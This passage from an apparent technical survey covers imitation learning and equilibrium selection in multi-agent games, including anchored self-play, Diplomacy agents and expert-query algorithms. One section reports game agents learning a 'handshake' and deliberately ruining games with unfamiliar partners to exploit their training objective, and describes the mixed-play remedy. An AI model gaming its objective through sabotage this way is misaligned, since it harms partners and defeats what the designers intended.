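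In the communication game, cloning was sufficient for the speaker, whose policy is a table with three entries, but listeners cloned from fewer than 1,024 observations scored too low to appear on the published chart. Agents trained separately by self-play could not understand each other. OSP reached high scores with relatively few observations.

The grid version of the Stag Hunt is the hardest test. Two agents move on an eight-by-eight grid for 100 rounds. A plant gives 1 to whoever steps on it, and a stag gives 5 to each agent if both step on it together. Early in training, a partner rarely reaches the stag in time, so agents learn to gather plants. Ordinary self-play never found the stag equilibrium. To create partners who hunt, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train them with plants worth nothing. With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt under the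 original payoffs, and it earned more than pairs of agents trained together without data.

These partners had all converged to a convention. The experiments do not show how OSP copes with people, who are less consistent.

### Anchoring play to a cloned policy

A related family of methods first clones the human records and then penalises a player for departing from the clone, which serves as an *anchor*. Let $\tau$ be the anchor and $Q(a)$ the expected payoff of action $a$ given how the others play. The player maximises

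$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of $\pi$ from $\tau$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ uses actions that are rare under $\tau$. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the player imitate more and pursue payoff less. If $\tau$ is uniform, the player's strategy follows the logit formula with temperature $\lambda$.

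The formula can repair a clone of pooled data. Take the 80/20 pool of driving records, from which each driver's clone learns to keep left 80% of the time. If both drivers use the formula with that clone as the anchor, they end at one of these equilibria:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of Left at each equilibrium | Encounters in which the drivers match |
|---|---|---|
| very large (pure cloning) | 0.80 | 68% |
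| 1 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.04, 0.25 and 0.998 | 93%, 62% and 99.7% |

When $\lambda$ is above about 0.225, there is only one equilibrium, and it favours the more common convention. Below that, keeping right is also an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on where the search starts. So $\lambda$ has to be large enough for the anchor to determine the convention and small enough for the payoffs to remove the mismatches.

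Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that anchored planning also describes people better than cloning does. Cloned policies are often weaker than the players they copy. Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, appeared to play worse than the strong players it copied in all but the fastest games. When Jacob and colleagues added search to a version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, its accuracy at predicting their moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In professional Go, adding search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but some search settings also won more than 90% of games against the clone alone. Search probably helps because strong players look ahead, while a clone copies their moves without doing so.

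Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, where the choice of equilibrium doesn't matter. For games with simultaneous moves, Jacob and colleagues introduced *piKL-hedge*. It simulates repeated play of the current turn, with each player choosing moves by a version of the formula above that uses the average payoffs so far.

### Diplomacy from scratch and with human data

Diplomacy has provided the most extensive evidence about conventions in a large game. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. In the no-press version, they cannot talk. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order names the exact move the other player makes. Allies who expect different moves therefore fail, even if either plan would have worked had both followed it. A player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds,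 divided by the sum of all the players' squares, so equally good players average 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78%. The seven-player experiments placed one agent among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that plans one turn ahead with networks trained on human games, and a "human start" agent that began its self-play from such networks.

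| One agent | Among six copies of | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human start | 0.5% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly among SearchBots and SearchBot did badly among DORAs, as one would expect of agents at incompatible equilibria. A difference in strength alone would not explain this, because the stronger agent would score above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one. The two runs of DORA are even clearer evidence, since they used the same method with different random seeds. The agent with a human start did well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs, so the starting point evidently affected which equilibrium the training found.

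However, starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it. The version that scored 36.3% never updated the human-trained network that proposed moves during training games, and its training stopped early. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that agents drifted away from human play as self-play went on, even if they had started from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich based their advice to use data only at the start on a theorem about exact best replies, and this drift limits where that advice applies.

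The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, used the anchor throughout training and play. Its planner treats each player as one of several types with different values of $\lambda$, because some people stick closely to habit and others calculate more. Diplodocus itself usually plays with the smallest value, so it chooses strong replies to the fairly human moves it predicts from the others. Its creators prove that the anchored equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof does not cover games with seven players.

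Diplodocus played against a mixed population of programs and then in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player was the program. BRBot is a best reply to the human clone. The 43 participants with at least five games are ranked by a rating that adjusts for the strength of their opponents.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank |
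|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | anchor throughout | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | weaker anchor for some types | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | best reply to a clone | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

In the tournament with people, both versions of Diplodocus did fairly clearly better than DORA, but their differences from BRBot were no larger than the standard errors of 4 points. In games among programs, where the errors were about 1 point, Diplodocus had a clear advantage over BRBot. According to the 2022 paper, a clone blunders more than people do, so a best reply to it learns to expect blunders. Because DORA ignored human conventions, it lost the superhuman strength it had shown with two players, but its score of 13% among people was still close to an average player's.

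### Anchored agents in 2025 and 2026

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to interpret one another's hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built stand-ins for human players by starting from a clone of human play and training it with reinforcement learning anchored to human games. Agents trained from the same clone without the anchor coordinated much worse with the stand-ins, and they soon played badly with copies of themselves too. Part of the drop therefore came from weaker play in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing the human convention.

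In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data an anchor needs. Their simulated cars earn 1 for reaching a destination and lose 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They cloned an anchor policy from recordings of human driving, froze it, and trained the driving policy on 20 billion steps of self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from the anchor. They computed the KL divergence in the opposite direction to Jacob and colleagues, so the penalty punishes the policy for neglecting actions that the anchor takes. They tested the policy by having it drive one car among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenes.

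| Method | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

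Half an hour of driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the remaining collisions were less severe. But the anchored cars left the road more often, so their overall success rate barely changed. The anchored cars caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time in the 200 hardest scenes.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from picking an equilibrium. Without the anchor, cars strayed from the recorded human's position by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres sideways, mostly because they took the same route too fast. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The simulator's rewards left out people's dislike of rushing, which is part of their payoffs. So the human data seem to have supplied a missing preference at least as much as they picked out a convention.

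The recorded cars cannot react. This makes the test easier because unusual driving by the tested car can't disrupt them, but harder because they may hit it where a person would have avoided it. Cars trained directly against the recordings caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than the anchored cars, but did worse among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that success in simulation may not carry over to real roads, and that they don't know how sensitive the method is to the quality of the anchor.

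### Working out the convention during play

A robot may have no offline data on the particular people it meets. Two pedestrians approaching each other can pass on either side, and their choice may vary from one encounter to the next. The robot can instead consider several candidate equilibria and observe which one the others seem to follow.

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, do this for players who move continuously and know one another's goals. Their planner starts a fast game solver from many random initial strategies. Each run ends at an approximate *local* equilibrium, from which no player gains by a small change of course. Every candidate $k$ starts with the same weight and predicts where everyone will be at the next step. When the robot observes the actual positions and speeds $x_t$, it updates

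$$w_k \;\leftarrow\; w_k\; p\big(x_t \mid \hat x_t^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\hat x_t^{(k)}$ is the prediction and $p$ a normal distribution that allows for imprecise behaviour. The planner merges candidates that have become the same equilibrium, and the robot plays its own part in the one with the most weight. It then repeats the process a tenth of a second later.

The evidence builds up quickly. Suppose two candidates' predictions differ by 0.2 in one coordinate, the variance is 0.1, as in Peters and colleagues, and the other agents follow the first candidate exactly. Each observation then multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, and ten observations multiply them by 7.4. The robot commits to one candidate instead of averaging them, because averaging a pass on the left with a pass on the right would cause a collision.

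Peters and colleagues found eight kinds of equilibrium when three players cross one another's paths. In two of them, everyone circles the centre, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players go through one at a time, with one equilibrium for each possible order. Over 100 simulated encounters, both the robot and the other players had lower average costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it picked one at random and kept to it. The same held for five players, but an average planning step took 3.2 seconds, far too long for decisions every tenth of a second. Updating one candidate took about 131 milliseconds with five players, compared with 2 milliseconds with three.

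The robot can only recognise an equilibrium that the solver has found, so the random initial strategies must cover everything people might do. The tests used game solvers to simulate the humans. These solvers had the objectives that the robot assumed, and they all followed the same equilibrium from the start. Peters and colleagues justify this agreement on the grounds that people can read subtle cues, and leave a test with real people to later work.

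Later planners don't assume that the robot knows what others want. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, estimate the other drivers' preferred speeds and lanes by maximum likelihood while driving, then solve the game with the estimates. In 100 simulated merges onto a busy road with seven cars, their planner had 1 collision, while one that assumed the others would keep a constant speed had 43. But their planner keeps a single estimate, and the solver returns a single equilibrium for it. If the other drivers are playing a different equilibrium, the planner can only fit the difference as a preference, the same error MA-AIRL makes with drivers who keep left. Liu and colleagues suggest inferring several possible intentions at once.

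Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, represent each agent's plan as a distribution over whole paths. A generative model learns from recordings how one agent tends to move, which can include passing on either side. The solver then reweights sampled paths to avoid conflicts, with a KL penalty for departing from the learned distribution. This is the same anchored formula, applied to paths instead of actions. Because the model learns each agent's paths separately, the anchor doesn't capture who gives way to whom, and a second network has to learn that as an interaction cost.

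### Training for many conventions

A learner with no human data can prepare for a range of conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) generates them one after another for cooperative games. Each new pair of agents maximises its own score minus $\alpha$ times the score it would get with the most compatible earlier convention. If the first pair hunts stag in the Stag Hunt with $\alpha = 1$, a second pair that also hunts stag would get $3 - 3 = 0$, while a pair that hunts hare would get $1 - 0 = 1$. The method therefore finds (Hare, Hare), which ordinary training for high scores might miss.

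Subtracting the cross-play score can reward sabotage. Agents can learn a *handshake*, a harmless action at the start that identifies a partner from the same pair. If the partner doesn't return it, the agent ruins the game to keep the cross-play score low. Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with *mixed-play*, in which some training games begin with moves from a mixture of the two conventions and then switch without warning to the agent's own pair, which is trying to score. An agent that has started to sabotage then lowers its own pair's score. In a small balancing game, agents trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the beam in 16% of games with the other convention. Agents trained with a moderate weight on mixed-play never did. When the weight was too high, agents copied the first convention in 24% of games.

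Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent to score well when paired with itself while imitating all eight conventions. They tested it with 25 people in Overcooked, a cooking game. In a kitchen where the cooks easily block each other, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by ordinary self-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner.

Practice with several conventions probably helped the agent mainly by preparing it for partners who strayed from the usual one, rather than by teaching it to recognise rare ones. Twenty of the 25 people most often followed the first convention, the one plain self-play had found. But nobody followed any convention perfectly, and more than half of the situations the agent met did not clearly belong to one.

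This kind of training works only if the agent can see how its partner behaves before it has to act. In the one-shot driving game, an agent trained equally for both conventions can do no better than 0.5, since it has to choose a side before it learns anything about the other driver. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 partners who differ in style and skill, some of them taken from early stages of training, and tests with 16 new ones. The same procedure generates both groups, so good results with the new partners don't show that either group contains the conventions people use.

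### Rare conventions, biased data and partners off equilibrium

An anchor that resolves a mixture in favour of the majority makes coordination with the minority worse. With the 80/20 anchor and $\lambda = 0.3$, a driver keeps left 99% of the time, and so matches people who keep right in 1% of encounters, compared with 20% for a plain clone. Observing the partner may not help if the anchor is strong. Suppose the records almost never show anyone keeping right, so that the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. A driver who is certain that the other car will keep right then does the same only 3% of the time at $\lambda = 0.3$, but 96% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the clone gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the driver will never take it, whatever the payoff or the value of $\lambda$.

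Biased records can select a convention that nobody follows. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, extend OSP to records that list actions without the states in which people took them. A discriminator pushes the agent to match the records, as in adversarial imitation, but only in how often it takes each action overall. This can rule out most policies. For example, suppose there are four equally common states and two actions, and one action makes up three quarters of the records. Only 4 of the 16 deterministic policies take that action in exactly three states. Tucker and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative record will push the agent to the wrong convention. If the record contained only one action, the agent would learn to use that action everywhere, even if doing so lowered its payoff.

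Small data sets are sufficient under the assumption that partners play an equilibrium, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose a hunter tosses a coin between Stag and Hare. A record containing both actions has zero probability under either pure equilibrium, so the most likely equilibrium is the mixed one. A learner who plays its part in that equilibrium chooses Stag a quarter of the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always choosing Stag would earn 1.5. A learner who cloned this partner and played a best response to the clone would find the better policy. In Diplomacy, however, the same approach produced BRBot, which did worse than Diplodocus in games among programs. Assuming that partners play an equilibrium is therefore not safer in every game, and neither is assuming that they will keep playing as recorded.

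People may also change conventions partway through. Peters and colleagues' update multiplies the weights over the whole history, so if each observation favours one convention by four to one, ten observations put the odds at about a million to one. If the partner then switches, the robot needs ten contrary observations to become undecided, and it follows the old convention until then. Allowing a small chance that the partner switches at each step would shorten the delay, but it would also make the robot quicker to abandon the right convention after a few odd moves.

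## Covering deviations by reweighting data or querying experts

A learner that has found the experts' equilibrium still needs to know how they would respond to deviations from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the clones' Nash gap depends on what they do after a defection, but the record contains no play after a defection. Several algorithms published since 2024 try to supply the missing response. MALICE gives extra weight to recorded states that a deviator would visit often. BLADES, MAIL-BRO, MURMAIL and their successors create deviations and ask the experts how to respond. All of these methods aim to imitate the experts' own policy, so none of them chooses between equilibria.

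### Reweighting the record

Behavioural cloning counts an error in proportion to how often the experts visited the state. MALICE, which Tang and colleagues adapted from a single-agent algorithm called ALICE, counts it in proportion to how often a deviator would take play there. The learner needs the demonstrations and an environment, or a simulator of it, in which to try out policies. Training repeats four steps:

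1. For every player and every possible deviation, run the current joint policy $\hat\pi$ with that player deviating, and estimate how often each state occurs.
2. Divide these frequencies by the experts' own frequencies to get a weight for each recorded state.
3. Compute the weighted imitation error for each deviation, and take the largest as the loss.
4. Move to the joint policy that minimises the sum of the losses from all rounds so far.

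The output is the policy, from any round, that does best on held-out data. In symbols, the loss of a candidate $\pi$ is

$$\max_i \max_{\phi_i}\; \mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_{\pi^E}}\left[\frac{\mu_{\hat\pi,\phi_i}(s)}{\mu_{\pi^E}(s)}\;\mathrm{err}(\pi,s)\right],$$

where $\mu_{\hat\pi,\phi_i}$ gives the state frequencies when player $i$ applies the deviation $\phi_i$, and $\mathrm{err}(\pi,s)$ is the difference between the learner's and the experts' action probabilities in state $s$.

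In the earlier example, 1% of games start in the broken state, where the clones wrongly cooperate. Their ordinary cloning error is only 0.02. But a player who always defects visits that state about 90 times as often as the experts do, so the weighted error is about 1.8.

If the final policy's weighted error is at most $\epsilon$, its Nash gap is at most on the order of $\epsilon u H$ in a game of $H$ steps. The factor $u$ is again the most that one joint action can change a player's expected return against the experts. Tang and colleagues compare a large $u$ to a car crash, a joint mistake from which even the experts could not recover. In the worst case, $u$ is proportional to $H$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $u = 2$ and 100 steps, the bound is 2, ignoring constant factors. If the experts' rarest state has frequency 0.01, the corresponding bound for cloning is 200, the largest possible Nash gap.

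This comparison favors MALICE, because a weighted error of 0.01 is much harder to reach than an unweighted error of 0.01. The broken state still supplies only 1% of the data, and the learner needs enough of those records to fit it well. Tang and colleagues don't calculate how many demonstrations that takes. The lower bound for learners with only recorded data also applies to MALICE, because the games in the bound's proof differ only in their payoffs, which running the environment doesn't reveal. If the experts never visit a state that a deviator can reach, the weight is infinite and the method fails.

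### Querying the experts along every deviation

BLADES removes the coverage requirement by querying the experts. It extends DAgger, a single-agent algorithm from 2011 that queries an expert about what to do in the states that the learner's own policy visits. BLADES also queries the experts in the states that deviations lead to. It starts from a cloned policy. In each round, it runs the current policy under every possible deviation by every player, queries the experts in the states it reaches, and trains on all the answers collected so far. The loss is the largest average error along any deviation, and the guarantee is again on the order of $\epsilon u H$.

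In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one round of expert queries can reduce the Nash gap from 20 to 0. If the clones always cooperate, the deviation "always defect" leads directly to the broken state. The experts answer that they would defect there, and the next policy does the same.

Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, meaning every deterministic policy a player could switch to. In a grid world with 72 states and four actions, a player has $4^{72}$ of these, about $2\times10^{43}$. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the loop makes the running time exponential in the number of states, although Tang and colleagues call the algorithms efficient because each round is a convex optimisation problem. A developer could restrict the loop to a short list of plausible deviations, such as the few alternative routes a driver might take, but the guarantee would then cover only those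 deviations.

### Searching for the damaging deviations

A player who wants to exploit the learned policy will use a best response to it, so the learner can ignore most other deviations. MAIL-BRO, by Freihaut and colleagues, uses this to avoid the loop. It assumes a *best-response oracle*, a procedure that takes one player's policy and returns a best response for the opponent. Each round, for player 1, goes as follows:

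1. Get a best response to player 1's current policy from the oracle.
2. Play the two policies against each other and stop at a random time, in some state $s$.
3. Ask the expert for player 1's action there, $a^E$.
4. Update player 1's policy in that state by

$$\pi_1(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\kappa\big(\mathbf 1[a=a^E]-\pi_1(a\mid s)\big)\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the step. Player 2's policy goes through the same steps, and the algorithm finally returns the policies from a randomly chosen round.

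The same update works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the clones choose at random in the broken state, so that the best response is to defect at once. Play then reaches the broken state, where the expert answers "defect". With $\kappa = 0.5$, this single answer raises the probability of defection from 0.5 to 0.62, above the 5/9 needed to deter a defector. The Nash gap is therefore zero, although the learner has not fully copied the experts.

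For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues prove that MAIL-BRO reaches an expected Nash gap of $\epsilon$ with on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ queries. The bound has no concentrability coefficient because the learner collects its data in the states that a best response visits. But the best-response oracle is a large assumption, since computing a best response requires the payoffs, which imitation learning is supposed to do without. Someone who knew the payoffs of a zero-sum game could solve it without any experts. The oracle makes more sense as a group of real opponents who know their own interests and try to exploit the learner.

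MURMAIL replaces the oracle with a search for states where the learner and the experts disagree. The opponent's goal is no longer to win. It receives an artificial reward in each state equal to

$$\sum_a \big(\pi_1^E(a\mid s)-\pi_1(a\mid s)\big)^2,$$

and reinforcement learning finds a policy that collects as much of it as possible while player 1's current policy stays fixed. Freihaut and colleagues call this policy the *maximum uncertainty response*, although the reward measures actual disagreement and would also be high where the learner was confidently wrong. The total disagreement along this path is at least as large as along the path of a best response. If the learner can make the larger number small, the smaller one must be small as well. The learner then draws a state from this play, queries the expert and updates its policy as in MAIL-BRO.

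The learner doesn't know $\pi_1^E$, so it has to estimate the reward by asking the expert twice in the same state. If the answers are $a$ and $a'$, the estimate is

$$\mathbf 1[a=a'] - 2\pi_1(a\mid s) + \sum_b \pi_1(b\mid s)^2.$$

Suppose the expert and the learner each choose between two actions by tossing a coin. The estimate is 0.5 when the expert's two answers agree and −0.5 when they differ, which averages to the correct value of 0. With only one answer, the learner could not distinguish an expert who tosses a coin from one who always takes the same action.

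To reach a Nash gap of $\epsilon$, MURMAIL's search needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds. Each round includes a reinforcement learning problem that takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ queries, so the total is on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$. For a gap of 0.1, that is $10^8$ before constants, compared with $10^4$ for MAIL-BRO. Halving the permitted gap multiplies the number of queries by 256 for MURMAIL and by 16 for MAIL-BRO. In a sketched extension of MURMAIL to $n$ players and arbitrary payoffs, the number of queries grows as $n^2$ rather than exponentially in $n$.

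Freihaut and colleagues compared MURMAIL with cloning on the seven-state version of their gate game, averaging over 1,000 runs. When the experts never passed through the gate, cloning failed, but MURMAIL's Nash gap kept falling. When the experts passed through it about three quarters of the time, cloning needed less expert data than MURMAIL. Cloning also learned faster in a random game with ten states where play could start in any state. Querying experts is therefore worthwhile mainly when the expert data leaves out states that a deviator can use.

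A learner with some demonstrations can start MURMAIL from a cloned policy, so that the search concentrates on states missing from the demonstrations. The cloned policy must give every action a positive probability, because the update multiplies the old probabilities and an action that starts at zero would stay at zero.

### Exploring before imitating

In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues reduced the number of queries to the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ with an algorithm called MAIL-WARM. MURMAIL is slow because each change in the learner's policy creates a new search problem. MAIL-WARM avoids this by searching against the experts, whose policy never changes.

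The algorithm first holds player 2 to the expert policy and trains player 1 to reach each state at each step, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. It keeps all the policies from this training, then repeatedly picks one at random, plays it against the expert and records the expert's actions. Ordinary behavior cloning on these records gives player 2's policy, and the algorithm repeats the procedure with the roles exchanged to get player 1's. States that no deviating player can reach with more than a tiny probability may remain poorly covered, but they can hardly affect the Nash gap.

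The $1/\epsilon^2$ rate is the best possible, because even in a game with one state, telling apart two slightly different versions of matching pennies takes that many observations of the experts. The table compares the guarantees, where $H$ is the horizon and $A$ is the larger of the players' action counts. The last column is for ten states, three actions, a horizon of 10 and a Nash gap of 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

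| Algorithm | Queries, order of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | $H^4\lvert\mathcal S\rvert A^2/\epsilon^4$ | $9\times10^{9}$ |
| MURMAIL | $H^{12}\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^4 A^5/\epsilon^8$ | $2\times10^{26}$ |
| MAIL-WARM | $H^7\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3 A^3/\epsilon^2$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |

MAIL-WARM has the best rate, but in this example its query count drops below MAIL-BRO's only when $\epsilon$ is under about 0.002. That count also omits the expert actions used in training, when the experts play against a player who is still learning to reach each state. The theorem's figures imply on the order of $H^8|\mathcal S|^4A^2/\epsilon$ such actions. This number grows more slowly than the published count as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the rate is unchanged, but in the example it is about three times as large. No group of human experts could answer this many queries, but the bounds describe the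 worst case, and tests on small games needed far fewer.

MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both steadily reduced the Nash gap in the three-by-three grid race, where the clones' gap stayed constant. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. The results held whether the experts played one equilibrium or a mixture of several, as expected in a zero-sum game.

### Features instead of states

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which is hopeless for a game like Connect4. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, from February 2026, replaces the number of states with the number $d$ of features that describe a state and a player's own action. For player 1, the assumption is that

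$$\sum_b \pi_2^E(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b) = \varphi(s,a)^\top M(s'),$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers and $M(s')$ is unknown. The player's average payoff against the experts must be linear in the same features. A *linear Markov game* is one that meets these conditions for every player. States with similar features then have similar consequences, so an observation in one carries information about the other.

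The paper's algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, keeps the two stages of MAIL-WARM but explores in a single run instead of training separately for each state. While one player follows the expert policy, the other gets an artificial reward for unfamiliar features:

$$\sqrt{\varphi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\varphi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{earlier visits}} \varphi\,\varphi^\top.$$

If each state-action pair has its own feature, this reward falls to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ after $N$ visits to the pair. The algorithm records the expert's action at every step, discards the explorer's actions and clones the expert from the record. It makes on the order of $H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$ queries, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the unknown weights. With one feature per state-action pair, $d$ is $|\mathcal S|A$ and the bound is slightly worse than MAIL-WARM's. The bound improves when fewer features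 can describe the states and actions.

Results in the grid race depended heavily on the choice of features. One feature for each combination of the 72 states and four actions gives 288 features, while a description based on relative positions needs only 80, which makes $d^4$ about 170 times smaller. The interactive algorithm reduced the Nash gap with both sets, and did so faster with 80 features. Cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly with both sets, but the resulting policies remained exploitable. With 262 features learned by a linear neural network, however, cloning alone brought the Nash gap to zero, because what it learned from states in the demonstrations carried over correctly to the others.

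Such carry-over can also go wrong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, features that make the broken state look like the intact one would lead the clones to cooperate after a defection. The paper's assumptions exclude such features, but a learner cannot check them in a state it has never seen. The features must also be able to represent the experts' equilibrium. In the paper's example, a zero-sum game, both of a player's actions always have the same payoff, so the player can mix them in any proportion at equilibrium. A policy computed from the payoffs alone would choose the actions equally often, even if the experts always take one of them.

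For larger games, a version called DQN-Explore-BC learns its features with a neural network. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it removed most of the exploitability that cloning left. In Connect4, where computing the Nash gap is impractical, the measure was how often the learned first player won. Against an approximate best response, the DQN-Explore-BC player won 21% of games and the clone won none. Against the weakest opponent, a solver with a lot of added noise, they won 97% and 54% respectively. A player at equilibrium would have won every game against every opponent, because the first player in Connect4 can force a win. Perfect solvers answered the queries in both games.

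### What a query settles

A query reveals what the experts would do in one state. To turn the answers into a policy, the learner has to assume that they all come from the same equilibrium. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the experts are solvers. It matters less in two-player zero-sum games, because averaging policies that are optimal from every state gives another optimal policy.

With more players, inconsistent expert answers can make a threat too weak to deter a deviation. Suppose two guards respond to a break-in by each going to the left or right door, and earn 1 if they choose the same one. A thief gains 2 by breaking in but loses 3 if the guards meet at one door. Guards who always go left deter the thief, who would net −1 by breaking in, and so do guards who always go right. Neither team ever sees a break-in, so the learner has to ask the experts how they would respond. If half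 the answers come from each team, every answer is correct for the team that gave it, but the learned guards choose independently and meet only half the time. The thief then expects $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ from breaking in, so the Nash gap is 0.5.

People may also not know what they would do in a situation they have never faced. Players who have always cooperated might say that they would forgive a defection when they would in fact retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy becomes exploitable if more than 4/9 of the answers are "cooperate". MURMAIL also needs two independent answers to estimate disagreement. If an expert chooses by tossing a coin but repeats the first answer for consistency, the learner would measure a disagreement of 0.5 where there is none, and the search would keep returning to a state that the learner already handles correctly. MAIL-WARM observes the experts'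 play instead of asking hypothetical questions, but it first has to lead them into the unfamiliar situations. For drivers, this would be safe only in a simulator.

Even if the experts answered queries in every state, the learner could not determine the payoffs, because many payoff functions fit the same complete equilibrium policy. If the rules of the game change, the learner has to query the experts again.

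Queries also don't improve a poor equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has only one state, so experts who hunt hare will answer "Hare" every time, and the learned hunters will earn 1 each instead of 3. In Tang and colleagues' common-payoff game, the clone's mistake lets both players escape an equilibrium that pays nothing. Queries would prevent this escape, because BLADES would find the deviation that leads out, learn the experts' response and block it. The Nash gap would then be zero, but both players would still earn nothing.
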